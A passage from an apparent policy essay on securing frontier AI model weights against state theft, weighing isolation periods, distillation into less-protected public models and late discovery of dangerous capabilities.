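Such a delay can be valuable. Rosen and Covino estimated in 2026 that China was seven to eight months behind the leading American developers. If a company isolated a new model for eight months, a thief who got it afterwards would gain much less of a head start. But the model would also sell best during those months. If the company released it after two months, it would still be worth stealing for most of the remaining six.

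Isolating a model also doesn't protect its abilities if the company uses it to train the models it sells. Developers often distil their large models into smaller ones, and the draft lists a protected model's outputs among the things to guard because others could use them to train their own models. If a company taught its public model to find software flaws as well as the isolated model does, a state could get that ability by stealing the public model, which would be less well protected.

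A company may also misjudge which models are dangerous. It might put a new model on the public cloud, copy it to several rented data centres and discover only months later what it can do. Nevo's emergency facilities could then house the model, but moving it there wouldn't recover a copy a state had already stolen.
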